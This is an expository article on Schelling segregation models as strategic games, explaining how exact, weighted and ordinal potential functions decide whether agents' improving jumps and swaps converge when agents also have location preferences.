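# Potential functions and the convergence of best-response moves in Schelling models with strategic agents and location preferences

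## Schelling's model as a game about where to live

Schelling's model of segregation is a simplified account of how two groups of people come to live apart, even when each person would be content in a mixed neighbourhood. Every agent belongs to one of two types, occupies one location, and moves if too few of its neighbours are of its own type. The economist Thomas Schelling set the model on a line in *Models of Segregation* (1969) and extended it to a checkerboard in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Since 2018, computer scientists have studied it as a game in which agents choose the new location they prefer and may care about the location itself as well as their neighbours. These moves may eventually stop or cycle forever. The main tool for determining which happens is a potential function, a number that increases with every move that benefits the agent making it.

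Schelling's first experiment began with a row of 70 agents, 35 of each type, in random order. An agent's neighbours are the four nearest agents on either side, and the agent is content if at least half of those eight are of its own type. A discontent agent moves to the nearest point in the row where that condition holds and inserts itself between two others. At the start about a third of the agents were discontent (24 by Schelling's count in 1969, 26 in 1971), and they took turns from left to right. Every move changes the neighbourhood at both the old and the new position, so after one round eight agents had become newly discontent. After a second round no agent was discontent. The row now consisted of six blocks of between 6 and 16 agents. Thirty agents had no neighbour of the other type, and over 80% of all neighbours were of the agent's own type. Everyone would also have been content if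 the two types had strictly alternated.

An agent's own-type share is the fraction of its neighbours who are of its own type, and its threshold, τ, is the share it needs to be content. Schelling set τ to 1/2 in the row and varied it on the checkerboard, which had 208 squares and 138 agents. An agent's neighbours there were those on the eight surrounding squares, and discontent agents moved to empty squares. In one run with τ at 1/2, the average own-type share rose from 53% to about five-sixths for one type and from 46% to about four-fifths for the other. Own-type neighbours ended up outnumbering the others by more than 4 to 1 with τ at 1/2, but by less than 1.5 to 1 with τ at about 1/3. Most of the increase in segregation came as τ rose from 35% to 50%. Later summaries tend to make stronger claims. *Schelling Games on Graphs* (Elkind, Gan and colleagues, 2019) describes almost complete segregation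 even when τ is below 1/2, but Schelling's boards support this only for thresholds near 1/2. Schelling worked by hand and warned that the samples were too small for serious generalisation.

### From a rule of movement to a choice

In both the row and board versions of Schelling's model, a discontented agent moves to the nearest spot that meets its demand, without comparing destinations. Schelling thought one could have guessed that this process would settle, because an agent who joins others of the same type makes them more likely to stay and makes neighbours of the other type more likely to leave. This reasoning is not a proof, and Schelling noted that the process might not settle within two rounds.

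Mathematicians who took up the model mostly replaced the nearest satisfactory spot with a random one, or had randomly drawn pairs change places. In *Schelling Segregation with Strategic Agents*, Chauhan, Lenzner and Molitor (2018) instead had agents choose where to go, moving only if they would be better off there. Their agents also have preferences over the locations themselves. They presented their game as the first strategic version of Schelling's model. Zhang had published a related game in 2004, but its agents like balanced neighbourhoods and can compensate one another, so a swap may leave one or both of the pair worse off.

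In the game, an agent who cannot reach τ anywhere will still move to raise the own-type share slightly, whereas under Schelling's basic rule that agent has nowhere to go. An agent who is already content may also move to a nicer place. Theorems about random movement are probabilistic. For example, Brandt and colleagues proved in 2012 that random swaps on a ring with τ = 1/2 converge with high probability. The game, however, does not specify who moves next, so a proof that the moves stop must cover every possible order of moves.

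Agents still do not look ahead. Each compares its present neighbourhood with the one it would have on arriving at the destination, and ignores what others may do afterwards.

### Jumps, swaps and their equilibria

In the game, the map is a graph, a set of locations (nodes) with an edge between any two neighbours. The graph can be a line, a ring, a checkerboard or an irregular street plan. A placement assigns the agents to locations, at most one agent to each. Chauhan and colleagues also allow neighbourhoods that include all locations within w steps, but adding an edge between any two locations within w steps of each other gives the same neighbourhoods with w = 1.

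A jump is one agent's move to an empty location, and it is improving if it strictly raises that agent's utility. A placement is a jump equilibrium if no agent has an improving jump. This is a pure Nash equilibrium, since no agent can gain by moving while the others stay put.

A swap is an exchange of locations by two agents, who make it only if both strictly gain. Swaps suit a full city, with as many agents as locations. A placement is a swap equilibrium if no two agents would both gain by swapping. Lenzner (2025) defines both terms in *Dynamics of Schelling Games*, a set of lecture slides. An agent in a swap equilibrium may still prefer another location but have no willing partner. Agarwal, Elkind and colleagues (2019), in *Swap Stability in Schelling Games on Graphs*, point out that two agents of the same type never swap if they care only about neighbours, since each would end up in the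 other's situation and one's gain would be the other's loss. If agents also care about the locations themselves, two agents of the same type may well have reason to swap.

Often several improving moves are open to an agent. The one that gives the highest utility is the agent's best response.

A placement can be an equilibrium even when every agent is discontent. Chauhan and colleagues give an example in which every location neighbours every other and n agents of each type fill the map. Each agent has n − 1 neighbours of the same type out of 2n − 1, slightly under half, so with τ = 1/2 everyone is discontent. The placement is still an equilibrium because no swap changes anyone's share.

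### What neighbours are worth

Let an agent have f neighbours of the same type and e of the other. Its utility can be the number f, the share f/(f + e), or the share capped at a threshold τ, min(τ, f/(f + e)), which stops rising once the agent is content. An agent's ranking of two squares on a checkerboard can depend on which utility it has. Suppose one square has three own-type neighbours and five of the other type, and another has two own-type neighbours and six blanks. An agent who counts own-type neighbours prefers the first, 3 against 2. An agent who uses the share prefers the second, 1 against 3/8. With a threshold of 1/3, the agent is content in both squares and indifferent between them.

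Schelling tried a rule based on the number of own-type neighbours. Every agent wanted three on the eight surrounding squares and was indifferent to the rest, and the board ended up about as segregated as when agents demanded half. Work on allocating houses and land also counts neighbours, but with no limit on how many count. Massand and Simon (2019), in *Graphical One-Sided Markets*, add up a weight for each neighbour an agent cares about. If the weight is 1 for agents of the same type and 0 for the rest, the sum is f.

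Elkind, Gan and colleagues use the plain share for jumps, and Agarwal and colleagues use it for swaps. Both groups allow more than two types, with e counting neighbours of every other type. Chauhan and colleagues use the share capped at τ. They write it as a cost that agents try to lower, max(0, τ − share), which ranks locations the same way. According to *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs* (2025), most strategic versions depend on the ratio of own-type neighbours in some form, though newer ones also have agents who value other types.

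The share is 0/0 for an agent with no neighbours, so this case needs a convention. Elkind and colleagues set the agent's utility to zero, and Chauhan and colleagues set its share to zero.

Whether agents care about the number of same-type neighbours, f, or about their share makes no difference on a full map where every location has equally many neighbours, since the share is then f divided by a constant. Elsewhere it matters a good deal. A newcomer of the other type doesn't affect an agent who cares about the number, but lowers the utility of one who cares about the share, by an amount that depends on how many neighbours that agent already has. The newcomer ignores this loss when deciding whether to move.

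### What places are worth

The simplest way to model preferences over locations is to add a site value to each agent's utility from neighbours. The site value is a number the agent assigns to a location regardless of who lives nearby. *Keeping Your Friends Close* (Elkind, Tsang and two co-authors, 2020) does this for buyers of plots in a growing village, some of whom want to be near the centre while others want a view of the mountains. A buyer's utility is the value of the plot, between 0 and 1, plus a bonus for each friend on an adjacent plot. If the bonus is above 1, one friend next door outweighs any difference between plots. Massand and Simon use the same sum for houses, which pairs of agents exchange when both gain. Neither paper divides the agents into types.

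Some models with random movement also include site values. In *A Heterogeneous Schelling Model for Wealth Disparity and its Effect on Segregation* (2021), each agent has one of two colours and is either rich or poor, and certain "urban sites" have infrastructure that mostly benefits the poor. If the incentives are large enough, poor agents gather on those sites. If the two colours also differ in income, the urban sites can segregate by colour even when agents care very little about their neighbours' colour, while the other sites stay integrated. Spreading the urban sites across the map reduces overall segregation, provided the incentives outweigh the preference for one's own colour.

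In the model of Chauhan and colleagues, an agent may have a favourite location and wants to be as few steps from it as possible, but being content comes first. An agent whose share of same-type neighbours is below the threshold τ chooses the available location with the highest share and breaks ties by distance to its favourite. A content agent moves closer to its favourite as long as its share stays at or above τ. In one variant, all agents have the same favourite, such as the most popular spot in a city.

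Elkind, Gan and colleagues found these preferences complex and hard to analyse, so they instead divided the agents into two kinds. Stubborn agents never move from their location. They represent residents who will not leave an area even when they no longer like the mix of people in it. All other agents are strategic and care only about the share of their neighbours who are of their own type. Agarwal and colleagues use the same division when agents swap locations.

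On a finite map, all of these forms can be written as site values. The cut-off share min(τ, share) takes only finitely many values, so there is a smallest gap δ between two different ones. Let D be the greatest distance between two locations, and give an agent the utility min(τ, share) − ε × (distance to the favourite), with ε positive but smaller than δ/D. Distance then never outweighs a difference in cut-off share but decides every tie, as it does when place ranks second. A stubborn agent can be given a site value above 1 for one location and zero for the rest, which keeps it there whatever its neighbours, since a share cannot exceed 1. The forms differ in the rate at which an agent will accept a lower share for a better place.

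### A ring of eight

A ring has eight locations, numbered 1 to 8, with 8 next to 1. Three agents of type A and three of type B alternate on locations 1 to 6. Each agent prefers a higher share of neighbours of its own type, with no threshold, and moves by jumping to an empty location. The last column counts mixed pairs, which are neighbouring agents of different types.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Mixed pairs |
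|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A | B | A | B | A | B | – | – | 5 |
| After jump 1 | A | – | A | B | A | B | B | – | 3 |
| After jump 2 | A | A | A | B | – | B | B | – | 1 |
| After jump 3 | A | A | A | – | B | B | B | – | 0 |

At the start every agent has a share of 0. The B at 2 jumps to 7, where its only neighbour is another B, and gets a share of 1. The A at 5 then jumps to 2, between two As, and also gets a share of 1, more than the 1/2 it would get at 8. The B at 4 now has an A on one side and an empty location on the other, so it jumps to 5 and its share rises from 0 to 1. Each jump was a best response, and the ring is now in equilibrium because every share is 1.

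Suppose that τ is 1/2 and that, in the last row, the B at 5 has location 8 as its favourite. Its neighbours at 8 would be a B and an A, a share of exactly 1/2, so it would still be content there and jumps to its favourite location. The number of mixed pairs had fallen with every earlier jump, but this one raises it back to 1. If the agent had no threshold and locations had values instead, it would gain from the jump only if location 8's value exceeded location 5's by more than 1/2.

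The outcome changes from the beginning if the B at 2 is stubborn and never moves. The B at 4 can jump to 7, then the A at 1 to 4, and then the B at 6 to 8. The moves stop there, with the A at 3 next to the stubborn B and a share of 1/2, because neither empty location is better for that A.

All these sequences end after a few moves. But on a grid where every agent has the same favourite location, Chauhan and colleagues found improving jumps that lead back to the starting placement, so agents who follow them never settle. What conditions on the map, the agents' preferences and the allowed moves guarantee that every sequence of improving moves ends, when agents move one at a time and in any order?

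## Potential functions and what they guarantee

If a game on a finite map has a potential function, every sequence of improving moves ends, because each move raises the function and it has only finitely many values. *Potential Games* (Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley, 1996) sets out the theory of such functions for games in which each player chooses freely from a list of options. Most of the theory also applies to Schelling's model, although two agents cannot occupy the same location and a swap moves two agents at once.

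### Exact, weighted and ordinal potentials

A state lists everyone's current choice. Let s and s′ be two states that differ only in the choice of one agent, i, whose utility is u_i. A function P of the state is an exact potential if, for every such pair,

P(s′) − P(s) = u_i(s′) − u_i(s).

Suppose agents x and y each choose to live on a hill or at a harbour, and may choose the same place. Each gets a utility of 3 if they live in the same place. Agent x also gets 1 from living on the hill, and y gets 2 from living at the harbour. Each cell below gives x's utility, then y's, then the potential.

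| | y on the hill | y at the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| x on the hill | 4, 3; P = 4 | 1, 2; P = 3 |
| x at the harbour | 0, 0; P = 0 | 3, 5; P = 5 |

If x leaves the hill to join y at the harbour, x's utility rises from 1 to 3 and the potential rises from 3 to 5. Every other move by a single agent also changes the potential by the same amount as that agent's utility.

A weighted potential follows each agent's gains up to a fixed positive factor w_i, which may differ from agent to agent:

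u_i(s′) − u_i(s) = w_i × (P(s′) − P(s)).

Multiplying y's utilities by 10 gives a game with no exact potential, but P is still a weighted potential for it, with a factor of 1 for x and 10 for y.

| | y on the hill | y at the harbour |
|---|---|---|
| x on the hill | 4, 30; P = 4 | 1, 20; P = 3 |
| x at the harbour | 0, 0; P = 0 | 3, 50; P = 5 |

An ordinal potential only has to rise whenever the mover gains:

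if u_i(s′) > u_i(s), then P(s′) > P(s).

*Priority Coordination Games* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) studies a small game that has a potential of this kind but not of the other two. Two vehicles, x and y, meet at a crossing, and each announces a low or a high priority. The vehicle with the higher priority goes first, and x goes first in a tie. Going first is worth 0 and waiting is worth −1.

| | y low | y high |
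|---|---|---|
| x low | 0, −1; P = 0 | −1, 0; P = 1 |
| x high | 0, −1; P = 0 | 0, −1; P = 2 |

This game has only two improving moves. When both priorities are low, y gains by raising its priority, and then x gains by raising its own. P increases with each move.

Monderer and Shapley call a function of this sort a generalized ordinal potential. They reserve "ordinal potential" for a function that rises if and only if the mover gains, and so stays level when the mover is indifferent. The crossing has no ordinal potential. When y is low, x is indifferent between low and high, and when x is high, y is indifferent too, so the function would have to be equal in the low–low, high–low and high–high states. But it would also have to rise twice on the way from low–low to high–high through low–high. Voorneveld and Norde (1996) proved in *A Characterization of Ordinal Potential Games* that a finite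 game has an ordinal potential if and only if no loop of moves contains at least one gain and no loss.

Papers on Schelling games often drop the word "generalized" from "generalized ordinal potential". Chauhan and colleagues use "ordinal potential" for any function that falls with every improving move, as does *Convergence and Hardness of Strategic Schelling Segregation* (Echzell, Friedrich and colleagues, 2019). *Single-Peaked Jump Schelling Games* uses the term for a function that its proof shows only to rise with every improving move. *Topological Influence and Locality in Swap Schelling Games* (2020) equates having an ordinal potential with the finite improvement property, meaning that every sequence of improving moves ends. The crossing is a counterexample to this equivalence under Monderer and Shapley's stricter definition. The looser usage does not invalidate a proof of convergence,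 and "ordinal potential" has the looser sense from here on.

### Why the moves end

A state that maximizes P is a pure Nash equilibrium, because an improving move there would raise P above its maximum. P rises with every improving move, so a sequence of improving moves from any starting state never repeats a state. In a game with N states, the sequence ends after at most N − 1 moves, and it can end only where no agent has an improving move. Both arguments work with an ordinal potential and hold for any order of moves.

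The bound of N − 1 is usually far larger than the actual number of jumps. The ring of eight has 20,160 placements, counting the six agents as distinct, but its agents settled in three jumps.

The agents may also settle at an equilibrium that does not maximise P. In the first table, both agents living on the hill is an equilibrium with P = 4, because neither will move to the harbour alone, although P is 5 when both live there. When the potential is exact or weighted, the equilibria are precisely the states from which no single agent's move raises P. With an ordinal potential, a state can be an equilibrium even if one agent's move would raise P. At the crossing, for example, x high and y low is an equilibrium with P = 0. A move by y would raise P to 2, but y would gain nothing from it.

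Monderer and Shapley also proved the converse, that a finite game with the finite improvement property always has an ordinal potential. *Potentials and Weak Potentials in Acyclic and Weakly Acyclic Games* (Milchtaich, 2026) gives a short proof. It defines P at each state as minus the length of the longest sequence of improving moves that starts there, which is finite because no sequence cycles. An improving move from s to s′ can be put in front of the longest sequence from s′, so the longest sequence from s is at least one move longer, and P is higher at s′. At the crossing, P is −2 for low–low, −1 when only y is high and 0 for the two equilibria.

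Using this potential to prove convergence is circular, because one has to know that the sequences end before one can measure them. The theorem still justifies looking for a potential, because one exists whenever the moves always end, though it may be unwieldy, and none exists if the moves can cycle.

### Rosenthal's congestion games

The best-known exact potential is older than the general theory. In 1973 the economist Robert Rosenthal described games in which players choose among shared resources, such as roads, and the value of a resource to each user depends only on how many use it. Let c_r(k) be the utility that each user of resource r gets when there are k of them, and let n_r be the current number. Rosenthal's potential is

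P = Σ_r (c_r(1) + c_r(2) + … + c_r(n_r)).

Suppose three agents choose between an east and a west district. An agent in the east gets 10, 6 or 1 when the district has one, two or three residents, and an agent in the west gets 7, 5 or 2 for the same numbers.

| Residents, east and west | Utility in the east | Utility in the west | Potential | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 0 | 1 | – | 10 + 6 + 1 = 17 | 3 |
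| 2 and 1 | 6 | 7 | 10 + 6 + 7 = 23 | 19 |
| 1 and 2 | 10 | 5 | 10 + 7 + 5 = 22 | 20 |
| 0 and 3 | – | 2 | 7 + 5 + 2 = 14 | 6 |

With one resident in the east and two in the west, a westerner who moves east raises their payoff from 5 to 6, and the potential also rises by 1. The two changes are always equal because the potential is a sum that can be built by adding a district's residents one at a time, each contributing the payoff a resident gets at that moment. The order of arrival does not affect the sum, so the mover can be counted as the last to arrive in both the old district and the new one. Moving therefore subtracts the mover's old payoff from the potential and adds the new one.

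That same move lowers total utility from 20 to 19, because the resident already in the east drops from 10 to 6 while the one left in the west rises only from 5 to 7. The change in the potential reflects only the mover's gain, so the potential does not measure welfare.

Monderer and Shapley showed that every finite game with an exact potential can be represented as a congestion game with suitably chosen resources. However, Alimi, de la Haye and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Entropy Potential for Type-Composition Games* that potentials built in Rosenthal's way rely on anonymity, meaning that it matters how many agents share a resource and not who they are. Agents who care about their neighbours' types violate this condition, so games with such agents need other kinds of potential.

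### Games in which some moves cycle

Without a potential, some sequence of improving moves cycles, but agents may still usually settle. Suppose x gets utility 1 for living where y lives and 0 otherwise, while y gets 1 for living apart from x and 0 otherwise. If the only locations are a hill and a harbour, x keeps following y, y keeps moving away, and there is no equilibrium. Now add an island that only y can reach and that gives y utility 2 whatever x does. The best response of y is then always to go to the island, and the moves end once it does. But the moves can continue forever if y keeps choosing the smaller gain of moving between the hill and the harbour, with x following.

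Games like this led Voorneveld (2000) to introduce the best-response potential in *Best-response potential games*. A function P is a best-response potential if, whatever the others have chosen, the options that maximise P for an agent are exactly those that maximise the agent's own utility. In the island game, P meets this condition if it is 2 when y is on the island, 1 when both are together on the mainland and 0 when they are apart on the mainland. A finite game has such a function if and only if it has no best-response cycle, and *Ordinal Games* extends the result to players whose preferences cannot be written as numbers. Milchtaich notes that a cycle in Voorneveld's sense may include moves between two equally good best responses, as long as at least one move makes the agent who moves better off.

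Best responses can cycle even in a weakly acyclic game, which is a game where from every state some sequence of improving moves reaches an equilibrium. In Milchtaich's example, which has three players with two options each, some sequences cycle, but from each state another sequence leads to the only equilibrium. If the next move is drawn at random and every improving move has some fixed chance, the players reach an equilibrium with probability one. In a game with a cycle, an adversary who chose the order of moves could keep them moving forever.

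Milchtaich also gives two equivalent descriptions of weak acyclicity. The first is that the game has a weak potential, a function that at least one improving move increases at every state that is not an equilibrium. One such function is minus the smallest number of improving moves needed to reach an equilibrium. The second is that the game has a priority rule, which forbids enough improving moves to make cycles impossible but always allows at least one at any state that is not an equilibrium. Someone who could choose which agents move, and where, could therefore bring a weakly acyclic city to equilibrium.

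The existence of an equilibrium is a weaker property, because best-response moves may never reach it. Suppose x can also move to the island, and each agent gets 1 if both are there. If only one is there, that agent gets −1 and the one on the mainland gets 0. Both living on the island is now an equilibrium, but neither agent will move there first, so from the mainland the chase never ends. A stronger requirement is that every subgame has an equilibrium, where a subgame is any game obtained by removing some of the players' options. Fabrikant, Jaggard and Schapira (2011), in *On the Structure of Weakly Acyclic Games*, proved that weak acyclicity follows if each subgame has exactly one equilibrium, but not in general if some have several.

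Papers on Schelling models use this distinction to describe how badly convergence fails. An improvement cycle shows only that improving moves may go on forever. To show that a game is not weakly acyclic, Echzell and colleagues construct cycles in which every step is the only improving move available, so no sequence of improving moves starting in the cycle can reach an equilibrium.

### Testing for an exact potential

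If a game has an exact potential P, the movers' gains and losses sum to zero around any loop of moves that returns to its starting state, because the sum is the change in P from that state to itself. Conversely, if every loop sums to zero, we can construct an exact potential by giving one state the value 0 and every other state the sum of gains and losses along any path to it from the first. The choice of path doesn't matter, because following one path out and another back makes a loop.

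In an ordinary game it is enough to check loops of four moves, in which two players change their choices in turn and then change back in turn. *Existence of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Finite Noncooperative Games* (2026) states the condition that when two players each make a move, their gains must add up to the same total in either order. This is enough because any loop can be rearranged, by swapping neighbouring moves by different players, until all of one player's moves come first, then all of the next player's, and so on. No swap changes the total gain. In the rearranged loop, each player leaves their original choice and returns to it while the others keep their choices fixed, so the gains add up to zero.

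For two players with eight options each, the counting formulas in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices* (2015) give 784 loops of four moves, but only 49 are independent, so 49 checks are enough.

In the first table, starting with both agents on the hill, x leaves for the harbour (−4), y follows (+5), x returns (−2) and y returns (+1). These changes in the moving agent's utility sum to zero. In the second table, the same loop gives −4 + 50 − 2 + 10 = 54, so no exact potential exists. At the crossing, y raises its priority, x raises its own, y lowers its priority and x lowers its own, for a total of 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2.

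Improving moves can be guaranteed to end even when a loop total is not zero. Lin and colleagues prove that they always end in their priority games, with any number of vehicles. They split a game's gains into a part that one common function can represent and a part that circulates. At the crossing, the circulating part is 1/2 on each of the four moves, and agents who respond only to whether they gain, not to how much, behave as if it were absent.

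### One location, one agent

The argument for four-move loops relies on players being free to move in either order, but agents on a map are not always free to do so. For example, x cannot move into y's location until y has left.

Put two agents, x and y, on three locations, so that one is always empty, and write 12 for x at 1 and y at 2. There are six placements. From each of them exactly two jumps are possible, since either x or y can take the empty location. Following the jumps gives

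12 → 13 → 23 → 21 → 31 → 32 → 12,

and no other jumps exist apart from these six in reverse. The whole game is one loop of six moves. It contains no loop of four, so every utility function passes the four-move test, including hopeless ones. Let the locations lie on a ring and let each agent get 1 if the other is at the next location clockwise and 0 if not. At 12, x is satisfied and y is not, so y jumps to 3, from where the next location clockwise is x's. Now x is unsatisfied and jumps to 2, and so on round the loop. Each of the six jumps gains 1. The total is 6, there is no potential of any kind, and there is no equilibrium.

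The correct test here is whether the six gains sum to zero. A four-move loop needs two empty locations, one for each of the two agents to move to and return from. A map with a single vacancy therefore has no four-move loops, however many agents it holds, and the test has to use longer loops.

The rest of the theory does not require each agent to be free to choose any location. P only needs to be defined on the placements that can occur. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) defines a potential the same way for games whose players limit one another's options. The proofs that a maximum is an equilibrium and that the moves end, and Milchtaich's construction from longest sequences, need only a finite list of placements and the improving moves between them, so they hold for both jumps and swaps.

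### Two movers at once

A swap changes the choices of two agents, so P cannot match the gain of a single mover. A potential for swaps must rise whenever both partners gain, but it can rise, fall or stay the same when only one gains, because that swap never takes place. Chauhan and colleagues accordingly describe a swap equilibrium as a 2-coalitional Nash equilibrium, a state in which no pair of players can gain by changing their choices together.

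A potential for moves by one agent, such as jumps, may not be a potential for joint moves, such as swaps. Suppose two neighbours can each build a high wall. Each gets 2 if there are no walls and 1 if there are two. If there is one wall, its builder gets 3 and the other neighbour gets 0. Building always raises the builder's utility by exactly 1, so the number of walls is an exact potential, and the only equilibrium has two walls. If the neighbours can also act together, they can take both walls down, which raises each one's utility from 1 to 2 but lowers the potential from 2 to 0. Each then gains by building again, so the moves can cycle. Convergence of jumps is therefore no evidence that swaps converge, and a game that allows both needs a single function that rises with every jump and every swap.

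### Adding site values

Suppose a game has an exact potential P, and each agent i also attaches a site value v_i to each option. Then

P + v_1(agent 1's option) + v_2(agent 2's option) + …

is an exact potential for the new game. When one agent moves, that agent's site value is the only one that changes, and it changes the sum by exactly what it adds to the mover's utility. The site values can be as large and as varied as one likes. With a weighted potential the same works after dividing each agent's site values by that agent's factor, w_i. In terms of loops, an agent who returns to the starting location has gained and lost the same total in site value, so site values cancel round every loop and leave its sum as it was.

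Ordinal potentials offer no such protection. Suppose each vehicle at the crossing values a low priority at an extra 1/2. Starting with both at low, y gains 1/2 by switching to high, and then x does too, where each gained 1 before. Then y gains 1/2 by switching back to low, and so does x, where both were indifferent before. The gains around the loop still sum to 2, but now all four moves are improving, and the game no longer has an equilibrium.

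Site values can turn a loop of four moves by two agents into a cycle exactly when the agents' total gains around the loop are both positive or both negative. Each agent makes two of the moves, and site values can shift gain from one of these moves to the other without changing the agent's total. If both totals are positive, as at the crossing, where each is 1, suitable site values make all four moves improving. If both are negative, the same is true in the opposite direction. Otherwise, in either direction, one of the agents cannot gain on both of its moves. The totals have opposite signs when both agents want company (−6 and 6 in the first table) or both want to be apart, and the same sign when one wants company and the other wants to be apart.

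Every form of location preference in the Schelling models described so far can be written as a site value, so convergence can depend on which kind of potential the neighbours' part of the game has. If that potential is exact or weighted, the moves end for every set of location preferences. If it is only ordinal, a proof of convergence for agents who care only about their neighbours may fail once the agents also have a favourite location. The proof that counts mixed pairs fails in this way on the ring of eight.

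## Counting neighbours and valuing places

The neighbours' part of the game has an exact potential when each neighbour adds a fixed amount to an agent's utility, whoever else lives nearby, and any two agents value each other equally. Write J(A, B) for the value that an agent of type A attaches to each neighbour of type B. It is positive if As like having Bs nearby and negative if they avoid them. Agent i at location x_i has the utility

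u_i = (sum of J(i's type, j's type) over i's neighbours j) + v_i(x_i),

where v_i(x_i) is i's site value for the location. An agent who counts own-type neighbours has J(A, A) = J(B, B) = 1 and J(A, B) = J(B, A) = 0.

### One potential for jumps and swaps

Call J symmetric if J(A, B) = J(B, A) for every two types, so that an A likes or dislikes a B exactly as much as a B likes or dislikes an A. J(A, A) and J(B, B) may differ. If J is symmetric, then on any map

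P = (sum of J over neighbouring pairs, each counted once) + (sum of all agents' site values)

is an exact potential for jumps. Site values can be added to any exact potential, so only the pairs need checking. When agent i jumps, the pairs that do not include i stay as they were. The pairs that include i contributed i's old utility from neighbours to P, and they now contribute i's new one. The change in P is therefore i's gain. The proof needs symmetry because P counts each pair once, so a single number has to serve as A's value for B and as B's value for A.

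When agents i and j swap, P changes by the sum of their gains. If their locations are not adjacent, the pairs that include i or j contribute exactly the two agents' utilities from neighbours to P, because no pair includes both. If the locations are adjacent, the pair i–j counts in both utilities but only once in P. The two agents are still neighbours after the swap, so this pair keeps its value and affects neither the change in P nor the change in either agent's utility.

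P therefore increases with every improving jump or swap, so any sequence of these moves, even one that mixes the two, eventually ends, whatever the site values.

Values can be set for each pair of individuals instead of by type, provided the two value each other equally, for example when friendship is mutual among the buyers of village plots. Neighbours can also count for less the further away they live, since the distance between two agents is the same for both. On a full map where every location has the same number of neighbours, the own-type share without a threshold also has an exact potential, because the share is then the count divided by a constant.

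### A path of four locations

Four locations lie in a row, numbered 1 to 4. Agents x and y are of type A, agent z is of type B, and one location is empty. Let J(A, A) = 2 and J(A, B) = J(B, A) = −1. The agents have these site values:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x (type A) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| y (type A) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z (type B) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Two jumps and a swap lead to an equilibrium.

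| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Pairs | Site values | P | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | x | z | y | – | −2 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| x jumps to 4 | – | z | y | x | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| y jumps to 1 | y | z | – | x | −1 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| x and z swap | y | x | – | z | 2 | 8 | 10 | 12 |

Agent x's jump raises its utility from −1 to 5, and P also rises by 6. Agent y then leaves x for a location it likes better, losing 2 in neighbours but gaining 4 in site value, a net gain of 2. When x and z swap, x gains 1 and z gains 2, and P rises by 3. No improving jump or swap remains.

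The last column shows why total utility is not a potential here. It counts every neighbouring pair twice, once for each partner, but every site value only once. When y jumped, y gained 2 and x lost 2, so the total stayed at 6. If y had valued location 1 at 3.5 instead of 4, it would still have jumped, gaining 1.5, but the total would have fallen by 0.5.

### When the place comes second

Chauhan and colleagues' agents consider the distance to their favourite location only after their neighbours. Agents who count own-type neighbours can rank places second in the same way and still have an exact potential. As with the cut-off share, a single sum expresses the ranking:

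M × (number of own-type neighbours) − (distance to the favourite), with M greater than D, the greatest distance between two locations.

On an 8-by-8 board where neighbours occupy the eight surrounding squares, D is 7, so M = 8 is enough. For this utility, J is symmetric, with J(A, A) = J(B, B) = M and J(A, B) = 0. The potential is M times the number of neighbouring pairs of the same type, minus the sum of all agents' distances.

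The proof fails when utility has a threshold, because another own-type neighbour raises the utility of a discontent agent but not of a content one, so the two agents in a pair may value each other differently. Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen (2012) show in *Dynamic models of residential segregation* that when each agent's neighbourhood is centred on its own location, an exact potential exists only if utility is linear in the numbers of neighbours.

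### Rents and total utility

H. Peyton Young first analysed Schelling's model with these tools in a 1998 book, using agents on a circle. *An extension of Young's segregation game* (Borchert, Burek and colleagues, 2015) adds a third type to his game. *A Dynamic Model of Residential Segregation* (Zhang, 2004) moves to two dimensions and adds rents. White agents gain π from each white neighbour, and black agents are indifferent to colour. In suitable units, each occupied neighbouring home adds 1 to the rent. One more neighbour is therefore worth π − 1 to a white agent if the neighbour is white, and −1 in all other cases.

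| | White neighbour | Black neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| To a white agent | π − 1 | −1 |
| To a black agent | −1 | −1 |

The two cross-type values are equal because both types pay them through the rent. Zhang proves that any jump or swap changes total utility by exactly twice the movers' gain, so half of total utility is an exact potential. All homes in this model have the same quality. The mover's old and new neighbours together gain exactly as much as the mover does, so selfish moves always raise total utility. This is no longer true when agents disagree about places, as the path of four shows, although P is still a potential.

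*Stochastic Stability in Schelling's Segregation Model with Markovian Asynchronous Update* (Istrate, 2018) uses total utility itself as the potential, which changes by twice the movers' gains. Each agent's utility also includes a constant that depends on the agent but not on its location, so the constant cancels when the agent moves and can be left out of the potential.

If the map is full and every location has h neighbours, P also gives the direction in which the mixture of types changes. Each A has h neighbours, so twice the number of A–A pairs plus the number of mixed pairs equals h times the number of As, and likewise for the Bs. Without site values, this gives

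P = constant + (J(A, B) − (J(A, A) + J(B, B))/2) × (number of mixed pairs).

Improving swaps reduce the number of mixed pairs if the cross-type value is below the average of the two own-type values, and increase it if it is above. Grauwin and colleagues derive a similar formula for a city of separate blocks with vacancies, and note that only the average matters, so mixed pairs can decline even if one type doesn't prefer its own. In Zhang's table the bracket equals −π/2, and any positive π is enough to make mixed pairs disappear.

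### Houses, friends and larger groups

The closest published result on site values comes from Massand and Simon, in whose model pairs of agents swap houses. Agents may attach negative weights to one another. If the weights between any two agents are equal in both directions, every sequence of improving swaps ends, so a swap equilibrium exists, although finding one can take very many swaps. Their potential is the sum of all agents' utilities plus the sum of all site values. This equals 2P, because the sum of utilities counts each pair twice but each site value only once.

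Ishizuka (2023), in *Graphical One-Sided Markets with Exchange Costs*, adds a mediator who charges or rewards each agent for an exchange and refuses any exchange in which the rewards exceed the charges. Swap equilibria still exist because every exchange still raises P, even if one agent accepts a reward to move to a house it likes less. Both agents must gain after charges and rewards, so their gains in utility add up to more than the net charge, which is never negative.

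The same argument applies when agents compensate each other directly, since P rises whenever one agent gains more from a swap than the other loses. Agents bargain this way in Zhang's *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world* (2004), but their tastes for particular places are random terms rather than fixed site values.

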